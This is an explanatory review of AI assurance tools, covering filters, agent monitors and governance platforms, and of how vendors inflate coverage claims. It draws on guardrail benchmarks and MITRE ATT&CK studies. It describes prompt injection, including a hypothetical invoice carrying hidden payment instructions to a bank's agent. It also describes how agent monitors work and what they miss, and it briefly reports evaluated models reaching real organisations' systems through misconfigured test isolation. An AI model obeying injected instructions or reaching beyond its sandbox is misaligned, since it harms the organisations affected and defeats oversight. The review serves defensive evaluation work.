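# Independent technical review of AI assurance tools and the checking of vendors' coverage claims

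## What AI assurance tools do and what their makers claim

AI assurance tools monitor, filter, test or document an AI system, or the content that passes through it, to support a claim that the risks are under control. Companies buy them when they put a chatbot in front of customers, let a software agent work on their code, or need to know whether a machine wrote a text. The makers publish figures for how much their tools catch, many of them based on the makers' own tests and counts. An independent technical review is an examination of such a tool against stated criteria by people who neither built it nor depend on the result.

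Demand for independent reviews comes from the difficulty of comparing tools. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 filtering systems from 17 developers under identical conditions because, they say, practitioners choosing among dozens of candidates have no reliable basis for comparison.

### Kinds of tool

Filters are the most common kind. In an application that runs on a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text), an input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply before it reaches the user. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists its harm categories as hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, and the customer sets the filter's strength for each. If someone asks a bank's chatbot for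 help threatening a neighbour, the filter can stop the request and return a fixed message.

AI-content detectors estimate whether a generative model produced a finished text, image or recording. For example, a lecturer can upload a student's essay and get back a score for how likely it is to be machine-written.

An agent monitor checks the actions of an AI agent, a model that can run commands, edit files and send data. Because agents can do these things, harmful actions are a bigger concern than harmful text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. Before the agent runs a shell command or changes files outside the project, a classifier decides whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project. In one example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the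 code), and the agent tries to delete the copies on the shared server. Anthropic built the monitor to block this because the user may have meant only the local branches.

Governance platforms keep policies, records and evidence. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for agents includes a module that grades a system's compliance, maps it to legal frameworks such as the EU AI Act and collects evidence for auditors. A compliance officer reads the module's output, and the module does not block users' requests. Products often combine several of these functions. The same toolkit, for example, also contains a policy engine that intercepts agents' actions as they happen.

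Each tool is separate from the AI system it watches, even when one company makes both. Anthropic's monitor runs on a Claude model, as the agent does, but it receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. A model may refuse a request that a filter let through, and a filter may stop a request that the model would have answered, so a good result for one is not evidence about the other. Waibl and colleagues point out that several well-known safety benchmarks measure whether a language model refuses bad requests, but testers sometimes run the same prompts through a filter and report the result as the filter's score. Many of those prompts came from a search for whatever worked on one particular model, so the score partly reflects that model.

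### Detection rate and false-positive rate

The part of a tool that sorts cases into harmful and harmless is its detector. (For an AI-content detector, "harmful" simply stands for machine-made.) Two numbers describe how well it sorts. Suppose a tester runs 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases through an imaginary tool:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
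| Harmless cases | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. Some makers publish the false-negative rate, the share of harmful cases that the detector misses, which is 100% minus the detection rate.

Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate means much alone. A tool that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but is unusable. When Waibl and colleagues tested tools on jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to drop its safety behaviour), the commercial product Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but its false-positive rate was 81.9%. The harmless cases in that test were unusually hard because many were innocent requests that the testers had written in the form of an attack, and a product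 that looks for that form will flag them. On prompt injection, a different kind of attack, the same product had a detection rate of 95.6% and a false-positive rate of 14.4%. A tool's error rates depend on the set of cases used to test it.

Makers can also reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic runs its monitor in two stages, a quick check that errs towards blocking and a slower one that reconsiders whatever the quick check flagged. In its own tests, the quick check alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages running, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Anthropic published both error rates, so readers can see the trade-off.

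### What "covers prompt injection" can mean

A coverage claim is a statement of how much of a defined set of threats, content or activity a tool handles. In December 2025 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, issued a list of ten risks for AI agents. Microsoft made one of the broadest coverage claims in April 2026, when *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presented the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks with fast, rule-like enforcement.

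Microsoft supports the claim with a list that names one or more features for each risk. For example, it lists a classifier that judges the intent behind an action for "goal hijacking", and isolation, declining trust scores and a kill switch for "rogue agents". Microsoft also reports more than 9,500 software tests across the toolkit, but gives no detection rate for any of the ten risks. An intent classifier will miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, and a reader of the announcement cannot tell how many. The list supports a claim about category coverage, the share of categories for which a tool has at least one rule or test, which is much weaker than what most buyers will understand by "address".

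The same looseness affects a single threat. Take the sentence "our product covers prompt injection". It can mean any of the following.

A customer could switch on a vendor's prompt-attack filter and still have no working protection. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists prompt injection among the attack types that the filter supports. But for two of the operations that developers use to call a model, the filter checks for prompt attacks only if developers mark the user's text with special tags. Developers can also set the filter to detect attacks without taking any action.

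Waibl and colleagues measured prompt-injection detection on two public datasets. PIGuard, a small dedicated detector, flagged 92.1% of the attacks and 0.3% of the harmless prompts. General-purpose language models flagged at most 69.2% of the attacks, though the testers had asked them to look for harm rather than injection, which may have lowered their scores. These results are far better evidence than a feature list, but they cover only two datasets and leave out agents and real customer traffic.

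A vendor's claim that its tool stops a threat in use is true only if the attack passes through the tool, the detector flags it, and something halts it before it does damage. The tool's deployment coverage is the share of harmful events in a real installation for which all three happen. Neither a feature list nor a benchmark measures this share.

Makers can use the same name for different threats. AWS defines prompt injection as a user's prompt that tries to override the developer's instructions. Anthropic uses the term for instructions that an attacker plants in a file, a web page or another program's output, where the user may be the victim. Two products could therefore both truthfully claim to cover prompt injection while covering almost none of the same cases.

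### Who assesses, and what they produce

Older industries have standard terms for the different people who check a product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines first-party assessment as work by the organisation that provides the product. Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a regulator who protects consumers. Third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. An outside consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as first-party, so a report from an outside firm is not necessarily a third-party assessment.

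A maker's published detection rate is self-assessment, and a bank's trial of a filter before purchase is customer assessment. The benchmark by Waibl and colleagues is third-party assessment, since none of them sells guardrails and they declare no competing interests. Some assessments don't fit these types well, such as an index of 24 guardrail systems that Waibl and colleagues mention. Its publisher sells guardrails, and the publisher's own products rank first in most of the categories. When it assesses rivals' products, the publisher is independent as ISO/IEC define the term, meaning free from another organisation's control. But a buyer also needs the assessor to be impartial, which ISO/IEC define separately as being objective about the outcome, and this publisher hardly is.

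The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took public comments on AI accountability and reported on them in March 2024. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) says that makers that assess their own systems have better access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluation is more mature than external evaluation. It also warns that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and that they often keep the results private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but lack the access to judge the risk. It covers the companies that build the most capable models, but a reviewer of a closed commercial filter has the same problem.

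The kinds of assessment differ in what the reader gets at the end:

- A benchmark runs the same cases through many products and yields comparable scores. It gives no verdict on whether any of them is good enough for a given purpose.
- A technical review looks at one tool in depth, against stated criteria, and yields findings about how it works and where it fails. (In the ISO/IEC vocabulary "review" has a narrower meaning, the consideration of whether the evidence already gathered is adequate.)
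- An audit establishes how far an organisation, process or product meets requirements that the parties fixed beforehand. Brundage and colleagues add that audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and propose four levels of assurance to mark this.
- Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product, process, system or person has met specified requirements. When a maker issues such a statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration.

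Buyers misread certificates more easily than the rest. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains that people most often associate certification with management system standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which concerns how an organisation manages information security. A filter company can legitimately hold that certificate, but a buyer cannot learn from it what share of prompt injections the filter catches.

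There are also agreed definitions of an audit, but much less agreement on how to attack a detector when reviewing it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft US guidance in early 2026, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI evaluations, excludes adversarial probing of safeguards from its scope.

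### Checking a claim and judging a tool

NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes two types of evaluation, and any kind of assessor may be doing either. Claim validation tests whether the system performs as its maker claims, within the limitations the maker stated. The other type measures the system against criteria that do not depend on the maker's claims, such as how accurately it does its task or whether it discriminates unlawfully.

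Claim validation lends itself to a yes-or-no finding, and, as NTIA notes, consumer protection law often provides a remedy when a commercial claim turns out to be false. Its weakness is that the maker chooses which claim is checked. For example, a maker might claim that its filter detects 90% of the attacks in a public dataset of English-language attacks. A reviewer reruns the test, gets 90%, and confirms the claim. But a Brazilian bank needs a filter that catches instructions hidden in Portuguese invoices and holds up fewer than 1% of legitimate invoices. The test covers neither requirement, and the filter may fail both.

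Narrower or vaguer claims are easier to confirm. A reviewer could confirm Microsoft's claim to "address" ten risks by checking that the ten listed features exist and work roughly as described. To measure how often each kind of attack gets through, the reviewer would have to supply a criterion, because the announcement does not include one.

ISO/IEC make a related distinction, although their terms conflict with NTIA's. They define verification as confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. An assessor can verify the claim "Our filter caught 95% of the attacks in our March test", but can at most offer evidence that "Our filter will protect your customer service" is plausible for that use, because the events haven't happened yet. In sales material, vendors often put the first kind of claim next to the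 second and leave buyers to infer that one supports the other.

### Why using the product does not settle the matter

Installing the tool and watching how it does shows a buyer its false positives reasonably well, but not its misses. Every false positive produces an alert, a blocked message or an annoyed user, which someone can look into, while a miss produces nothing. In the table above, the buyer would receive 95 alerts and could check each one. The other 105 cases would produce no alert, and the buyer couldn't tell the 10 harmful ones from the 95 harmless ones. A quiet month may mean that the tool stopped every attack, that nobody attacked, or that the attacks went through.

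Some misses are discovered later, when an employee finds the deleted database or a customer complains, but less visible failures, such as a leaked document, are more likely to go unnoticed. The makers face the same difficulty. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions on which to test its monitor, and it knew of them because an employee had refused the action or because it had been flagged afterwards. Users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, and Anthropic describes how they stop paying attention, so the set could easily be missing dangerous actions that inattentive employees approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a later study of real use, which examined sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, so the sample excluded any harmful sessions that the pipeline had missed.

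To count misses, someone has to know the right answers independently of the tool. A buyer can test for misses either by sending through cases whose answers are already known or by having people label a sample of the traffic that raised no alert.

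## How coverage of threat categories is counted

Counting misses takes cases with known answers. To work out category coverage, a maker needs only a list of threats and its tool's own rules and tests:

category coverage = categories with at least one rule or test ÷ categories in the list

A tool with rules for 8 of 10 listed risks has 80% coverage, even if it misses most of the attacks in all eight. The figure depends on who wrote the list, how finely they divided it, and what the vendor counts as a rule for a category.

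Vendors of conventional security software have counted this way for years, and researchers have checked how they do it. The usual list is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. "Credential Access" is a tactic, and one of its techniques is "OS Credential Dumping", which means copying passwords or similar secrets out of the operating system. Procedures are the level below techniques, and are the exact commands and tools that particular attackers have used.

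### Three products and 191 techniques

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues at the University of Illinois examined the detection rules of three commercial products that look for attacks on laptops and servers. Each rule searches for a specific pattern. For example, one Carbon Black rule looks for someone using a Windows utility to clear the event logs, and the vendor labelled it with the technique "Indicator Removal" from the list. The researchers collected the rules in October 2022 and counted the techniques that appeared on at least one label.

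| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered (of 191) | Technique coverage | Tactics covered (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 13 |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 14 |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 13 |

A technique adds the same amount to the coverage figure whether it has one rule or many. Splunk had nearly twice as many rules as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques, because the vendors write many rules for some techniques and few for others. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted Windows programs. Across the three products, 10% to 13% of techniques had only one rule.

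Buyers tend to read too much into the coverage percentage. A cyber-risk assessment company told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often choose products by their advertised ATT&CK coverage and take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

### What belongs in the denominator

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. Three of the researchers read MITRE's description of each one and worked out why a vendor might have left it alone. The most common reasons were:

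- For 21 techniques, the known ways of detecting them don't work well. Some attackers, for instance, check that they are on the right machine before doing anything, and a rule that looks for such checks will produce many false alarms. MITRE's own text warns of the problem for 14 of the 21.
- Another 13 are aimed at systems other than laptops and servers with the product installed, such as cloud infrastructure.
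- Nine depend on which applications the customer runs.
- Nine come with detection advice too vague to turn into a rule.
- Eight happen on other people's platforms, as when an attacker reads an organisation's social media pages.

A few techniques involve hardware, USB drives or long chains of events. The researchers found more than one reason for some techniques and could find none for two. They inferred these reasons from MITRE's descriptions because the vendors did not explain their choices.

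The reasons make a fair case for a shorter list. Software on a laptop can't detect a stranger reading the company's social media, so it seems harsh to count that as a gap in the product. But shortening the list changes the result a great deal. Carbon Black's 105 techniques are 55% of the full 191. Excluding the 53 techniques that no product covered leaves 138, which raises Carbon Black's coverage to 76% without the vendor adding any rules. The 76% is calculated here from the study's counts and is not one of its findings.

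Dropping entries that no product covers is also a poor way to shorten a list, because it hides the gaps that all the products share. Some of those gaps could be filled. Virkud and colleagues also examined Sigma, an open collection of rules from hundreds of contributors, and found that it covered 151 techniques, 13 more than the three commercial products covered together. At least 13 of the 53 techniques that those products missed therefore had a rule in Sigma. Those rules may vary in quality, since contributed rules may not all go through the same checks.

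The list also changes. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 216 techniques for the October 2025 version, and the security company SCYTHE counts 222 in the April 2026 version. If Carbon Black's rules had not changed and all 105 techniques they covered had stayed on the list, its coverage would, by simple arithmetic, have fallen from 55% to 49% and then to 47%. Coverage percentages are therefore hard to compare unless the version of the list is given.

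Even the full ATT&CK list is incomplete. MITRE adds only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified in real attacks, so a new method may be missing. MITRE staff told the Illinois researchers that the most common misconception they encounter is that ATT&CK contains every attack technique. A vendor that writes its own list can reach 100% more easily, by listing only what its tool does. AWS's six harm categories, for example, describe what its filter looks for, so the filter covers all six by definition.

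### How finely the list is divided

The three products covered between 93% and 100% of the tactics but only about half of the techniques. Both counts used the same rules. A broad category is easy to cover because covering any one of its many techniques is enough.

MITRE changed the division in April 2026, when it split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth", which is about hiding, and "Defense Impairment", which is about damaging the defences (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). A product that had rules for all 14 tactics, but whose only Defense Evasion rules concerned hiding, would have dropped from 14 out of 14 (100%) to 14 out of 15 (93%) without getting any worse.

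A product can also handle attacks within a single technique very differently. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) reports results from Picus Labs, which ran simulated attacks against companies' working defences. The defences blocked Mimikatz, a well-known program for stealing credentials, 94% of the time when it read them from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins. They blocked it 17% of the time when it took credentials from other places in memory, and 3% when it read them from the registry, a Windows settings database. These are a vendor's own figures, and they measure blocking rather than detection. But a product with one rule for the best-known method could claim to cover the technique, OS Credential Dumping, and be nearly useless against the other two methods. MITRE's guidance warns users against assuming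 that a rule for one method is enough.

### What earns a tick

Some rules count towards coverage although analysts will rarely act on them. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score based on how likely an alert is to mean a real attack and how much damage that attack could do. Analysts use the scores to decide which alerts to look at first. When Virkud and colleagues removed the rules with low and medium scores, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%.

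Carbon Black has no risk score, so the halving was found only for Splunk and Elastic. Carbon Black does have a severity score, which measures potential damage alone. Removing its low- and medium-severity rules lowered its coverage only from 55% to 46%. The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers borrowed them from a scale for rating software vulnerabilities, and each vendor's developers assign scores in their own way. Still, roughly half of the techniques that Splunk and Elastic covered had no rule that the vendor itself scored as high risk.

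One rule can also count as coverage of several techniques. About 15% of the rules in the study had more than one technique label. One Splunk rule detects certain Windows system processes starting PowerShell, a command-line tool that administrators and attackers both use. Splunk labeled it with six techniques from five tactics. The labels are defensible, since an attacker might start PowerShell that way for several purposes, but a few such broad rules can count as coverage of many techniques.

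The vendors also disagree about which technique labels to give a threat. The researchers looked for rules that named a specific threat, such as a piece of malware, a software flaw or a criminal group, and found 37 threats named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Across all 37 threats, 37 of the 296 labels (12.5%) matched.

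Some disagreement is expected, because a criminal group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its behaviour. But the researchers also found disagreement where the rules were almost identical. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule that looks for a Windows network utility, nslookup, running with particular options. Elastic labelled this behaviour as attackers communicating with a machine they control, while Splunk labelled it as data theft. To a buyer comparing the two products box by box, each appears to fill a gap in the other, so the buyer might pay for both even though they catch the same command.

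A MITRE staff member told the researchers that the inconsistency may not be a problem and could even be good. That is reasonable if the labels are meant to help an analyst understand an alert, because nslookup can serve either purpose, but the inconsistency doesn't help someone counting the categories covered.

### MITRE's product tests and the "100%" claims

MITRE also runs attacks against products, which yields much better evidence than a count of rules. Vendors volunteer their products for its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018. Trifiletti describes the procedure in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. MITRE's staff choose a real group of attackers, study its methods and tools, recreate its attack, and carry it out on a test network where the products are running. They break the attack into sub-steps and record how each product responds to each one.

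In the latest published round, a sub-step could receive one of four main ratings. "Technique" means the product raised an alert and identified the technique, "Tactic" means it identified only the attacker's goal, "General" means it only flagged the activity as suspicious, and "None" means it raised no alert. MITRE publishes these ratings but doesn't add them up into a score or rank the vendors, so vendors usually calculate the percentages in their advertisements themselves.

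Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, show how much room that leaves. After an earlier round, which imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack. The 20 steps consisted of 174 sub-steps. CrowdStrike's product had no record of 22 of them, and it raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 that it did record. The same test therefore supports three quite different percentages (the last two are arithmetic):

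| What is counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steps detected, by CrowdStrike's count | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Sub-steps of which the product had some record | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Sub-steps for which it raised an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

MITRE published its latest results in December 2025. In this round, it imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees and exploits cloud services, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group (MITRE, 2025). Eleven vendors took part: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure.

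Sophos announced "100% detection" of all 90 sub-steps, but a footnote limits the claim to the "Configuration Change" run. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German trade article, explains that vendors may adjust their settings during the test and that MITRE marks the detections that follow such a change. Such a result shows that the vendor can set up its product to catch an attack it already knows about. MITRE also names the attackers months in advance, so vendors can prepare before the first run.

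The article re-counts the raw data more strictly, accepting only "Technique" and "Tactic" ratings and only detections made without a configuration change. Three of the eleven products still detected 89 or 90 of the 90 sub-steps, so a claim of 100% can be close to the truth. But the median product detected 33 and the weakest 10. Another product detected none of the 62 sub-steps of the Scattered Spider attack but 23 of the 28 in the Mustang Panda attack. Its overall score, which works out to 26%, doesn't show this difference.

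Claims about false alarms need the same care. One of the protection tests in the 2025 round consisted entirely of harmless activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* names Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos as the vendors whose products blocked some of it. Cybereason nevertheless advertised perfect scores in detection and protection "with no false positives". Cynet claimed "zero detection false positives", which does not cover the protection tests.

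Detecting every technique may not be desirable, because some techniques, such as looking through files and folders, are also things most employees do. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, an analysis of an earlier round, points out that a product that raises an alert for every technique may overwhelm its users with alerts about ordinary work, and that some security teams would prefer a record of such activity to an alert. ESET argues that analysts only need enough detections of the common or serious techniques to respond to an attack. ESET sells one of the tested products, so it has a reason to play down missed steps, but its argument holds for any technique that is mostly innocent.

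*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number of vendors taking part in MITRE's test fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying that they wanted to use their resources elsewhere. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that his team may have made the test too hard that year. Several large vendors have joined a new programme from the British testing company SE Labs, which expects to publish results in January 2027. For now, buyers cannot compare Microsoft's product with CrowdStrike's on the latest MITRE attacks.

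### Threat lists for AI

Makers of AI assurance tools have begun to count coverage in the same way. Microsoft, for example, claims to address all ten of OWASP's risks for AI agents, and counts a risk as addressed if one of its product features deals with it. The October 2026 version of MITRE's list also adds techniques that focus on AI. The Illinois percentages don't apply to AI tools, because they come from products that protect ordinary computers, but the fraction has the same problems when it is used for AI tools.

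A list of ten risks is about as coarse as ATT&CK's list of 14 tactics, which all three products in the study covered almost completely. One of the ten risks is goal hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to pursue the wrong aim. The attacker's instructions might arrive in a web page, an email, a shared document, the output of another program or a message from another agent. A tool that checks only web pages would be counted as covering goal hijacking, but if the list had an entry for each of the five routes, the tool would cover one of five. If all ten risks were divided into five in this way, and the tool handled one route for each, its coverage would be 100% on the short list and 20% on the long one.

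A filter that reads users' messages cannot detect an agent deleting files, just as a program on a laptop cannot detect someone reading social media on another device. The filter's maker could fairly say that file deletion is outside the product's scope. But a company that buys only the filter still has an agent that can delete files, so file deletion should stay in the denominator when the buyer calculates coverage, even if the maker leaves it out.

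Vendors are also likely to label threats differently. Suppose a hidden instruction in a web page causes an agent to email a customer list to a stranger. One vendor might count its rule against this under prompt injection and another under data leakage, and both would be right. AWS and Anthropic already use "prompt injection" for different threats.

Many AI detectors are trained models, and nobody can tell by inspecting them what they will flag. The Illinois researchers mostly didn't face this difficulty, because the rules they studied are fixed searches, and anyone who reads a rule can work out which commands will trigger it. A trained detector may miss attacks in a category its maker claims to cover, or catch attacks in a category its maker never listed, much as some of the general-purpose models in the tests by Waibl and colleagues caught prompt injections without instructions to look for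 them. Neither a tick nor a blank is a good guide to such a detector's performance until someone runs attacks from that category, and the result then depends on which attacks the tester picks.

### Why mappings are still worth making

A shared list gives people who use different products a common vocabulary. When an alert has an ATT&CK label, an analyst learns what the attacker may be trying to do as well as which pattern matched. Virkud and colleagues consider ATT&CK useful for explaining alerts in this way, but they call coverage of the list a poor measure of how well a product detects attacks.

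A mapping also shows which threat categories a product doesn't cover. In the Illinois study, Carbon Black had no rules for "Resource Development", the stage at which attackers acquire the servers and accounts they will use, and Elastic had none for "Reconnaissance", the stage at which they gather information about the target. A customer could learn this before buying, without running any tests, and look for protection elsewhere. Similarly, a bank whose AI assistant reads invoices can see that a vendor's mapping lists no feature that checks documents for hidden instructions, and ask about it.

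For a rule-based product, a blank is better evidence than a tick. A blank means the maker lists no rule, so the product probably has no dedicated detection, while a tick could stand for 142 rules or one weak one. But the maker may have put the relevant rule under another label, and Virkud and colleagues warn that a more general rule may catch a threat that has no dedicated one. A blank is therefore a reason to question the maker but doesn't prove a gap in detection.

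Blanks are informative only if vendors are willing to leave them. A vendor that competes on the number of categories it claims to cover can fill an empty one with a rule that hardly ever helps, and the buyer then can't see that the category is poorly covered. The three vendors in the Illinois study left about half of the techniques blank, even though high coverage helps sell security products. The researchers think negligence is an unlikely explanation and take the blanks as a sign that much of the list is unsuitable for rules of this kind.

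## The difference between detecting a threat and controlling it

A tool can have a good rule for an attack and the attack can still succeed. Suppose a bank has an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments, and has bought a filter to catch instructions hidden in documents. A criminal sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay the money into a different account. The filter saves the bank's money only if all of these things happen:

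1. The invoice passes through the filter.
2. The filter flags it.
3. A person or a program acts on the flag, for instance by holding the payment.
4. The hold takes effect before the money leaves.

Only events for which all four happen count towards deployment coverage.

### From 80% detection to 50.4% control

Suppose criminals send the bank 1,000 of these invoices in total:

| Stage | Invoices | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 1,000 |
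|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals send them | 1,000 | | 100% |
| They reach the filter | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| The filter flags them | 720 | 80% | 72% |
| The bank stops them in time | 504 | 70% | 50.4% |

The vendor can truthfully report 80% detection, since its filter flagged 720 of the 900 invoices it received. But the bank stopped only 504 of the 1,000, so deployment coverage is 50.4%. It is the product of the three shares in the middle column:

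deployment coverage = share that reaches the tool × detection rate × share of flagged events stopped in time = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.504

The multiplication is exact only if the detection rate was measured on the same 900 invoices. A vendor's published rate usually comes from a test set, so using it gives an estimate.

Of the 496 invoices that succeeded, 100 never reached the filter, the filter missed 180, and it flagged 216 that nobody stopped in time. The last group is the largest, so buying a better detector may not be the best use of the bank's money. If the other shares stayed the same, deployment coverage would rise to 56% if every invoice went through the filter, to 63% with a perfect detector, and to 72% if every flagged invoice were stopped. In practice the shares affect one another. A more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms, and staff with more alerts to read may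 act on a smaller share of them.

The bank could not work out the 50.4% from the filter's own records, which don't identify the 180 misses or contain the 100 invoices that took another route.

### Where harmful events get through

Some traffic bypasses the tool entirely. A team at the bank might connect a new application directly to the model, or an employee might paste an invoice into a chatbot that the bank doesn't manage. Other gaps come from the product's design. For example, Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent doesn't check file reads.

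Responding well to the threats a tool covers doesn't close these gaps. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes tests in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA played the attacker. At one organisation, the testers first broke into three computers, but the security team cut off each one within 20 minutes, and the testers had to abandon their original plan. They then resumed on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, and weaknesses in account permissions and cloud settings gave them routes to the most sensitive systems. The organisation had done well at all four steps for attacks on its computers, but it needed other defences for its accounts.

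Even when an event reaches the tool, the detector may not receive the part that shows the harm. Some monitors, for example, read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic could return that reasoning to developers in full, OpenAI returned only summaries, and Google's programming interface returned only a signed code that authenticates the reasoning without revealing it. A monitor that works well on the full text would get less information from the summaries and none from the code. Even the full text is an imperfect guide, because models sometimes write reasoning that doesn't match how they reached the answer.

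A tool may be set to flag threats without blocking them. Customers have good reasons to use a detect-only mode, such as the one in AWS's filter, for a while. For example, they may want to find out how many legitimate requests the filter would block. If nobody changes the setting afterwards, the filter keeps detecting threats at the same rate but doesn't stop any of them.

Alerts also help only if someone reads them. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported on its review of tests of American weapon systems. WRAL, a US broadcaster, quotes its finding that intrusion detection systems "correctly identified test team activities". But one system was "always 'red'", and its operators had stopped paying attention. According to The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018), some of them did not notice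 warnings of a simulated breach. That system would have scored well on a count of correct detections. It may also have had a very high false-positive rate, in which case the false alarms were partly why its operators ignored it.

The same failure can happen with logs, which are useful only if an organisation collects and reads them. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO told three US government bodies to monitor their cloud systems properly, including by collecting and reviewing audit logs. GAO also told them to review the security material that their cloud providers send them.

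How quickly a tool must respond depends on the harm. Twenty minutes was quick enough to disrupt the human testers in the CISA exercise, but an AI agent can delete a database in seconds. If the harm can't be undone, the tool has to hold the action until it has finished checking, as Anthropic's monitor does. A later alert may still help the company recover or prevent a second attack, but the first attack counts as a failure when the company calculates deployment coverage.

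### What four vendors' documentation shows

Ansari's study, dated September 2026, is about which controls a government could require while an AI model is in use, a broader question than assurance tools. Ansari examined the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and AWS's Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026, covering AWS in less detail than the others. He lists 20 kinds of control, including output filters, records of who made each request, limits on what agents may do, and ways to shut a service down.

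Ansari found that at least one major provider already had the underlying technology in commercial use for 15 of the 20 controls. He rates these 15 "currently deployable", but warns that the rating doesn't certify the complete control. The 15 out of 20 is therefore close to a category coverage figure, the share of controls for which a provider has something to offer. It doesn't measure how many customers use the controls or how many attacks they stop.

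The details show how much the providers leave to the customer:

- **Output filters.** OpenAI's moderation filter is a separate service. It checks a request or a reply only if the developer's program sends it there. AWS sells its filter as an extra layer that the customer configures, and Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds in each of four harm categories. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers.
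- **Logs.** Google always records administrative changes, but the customer has to turn on the logs of who accessed which data separately. For other companies' models on its platform, it can log requests and replies only if the customer uses an address tied to a particular region. The global address doesn't support this.
- **Sandboxes.** A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can run programs without affecting anything else. Ansari counts sandboxing as available from all four vendors. But by his own account only OpenAI supplies one as a finished product, and the others mainly give customers guidance on building their own.

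All four vendors could get a tick for output filtering, and a company that uses one of them could still have no filter running. A vendor writes its documentation for all its customers, so the documentation describes what a customer can switch on. To learn what a particular company has switched on, someone has to check that company's settings and send a test case through its system.

Ansari also rates each control against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine four roles with three levels of capability. He rates output filtering adequate against only two of them, the least capable users and the least capable deployers (companies that offer an AI service to others). One reason is that a deployer that runs the model on its own machines can turn the filter off. These ratings are judgements based on documents and earlier research, since Ansari did not attack any of the products. A second person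 independently checked seven of his 20 availability ratings, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

Companies that build AI systems can make the same mistake with their own controls. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during some of their evaluations, models had got into real organisations' systems because configuration errors left supposedly isolated test environments open. A reviewer who had read only the description of those environments would have recorded isolation as present. A test plan describes the intended isolation, so the people running the test have to confirm it in the live environment before they rely on it.

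### Refusals in GAO's chatbot tests

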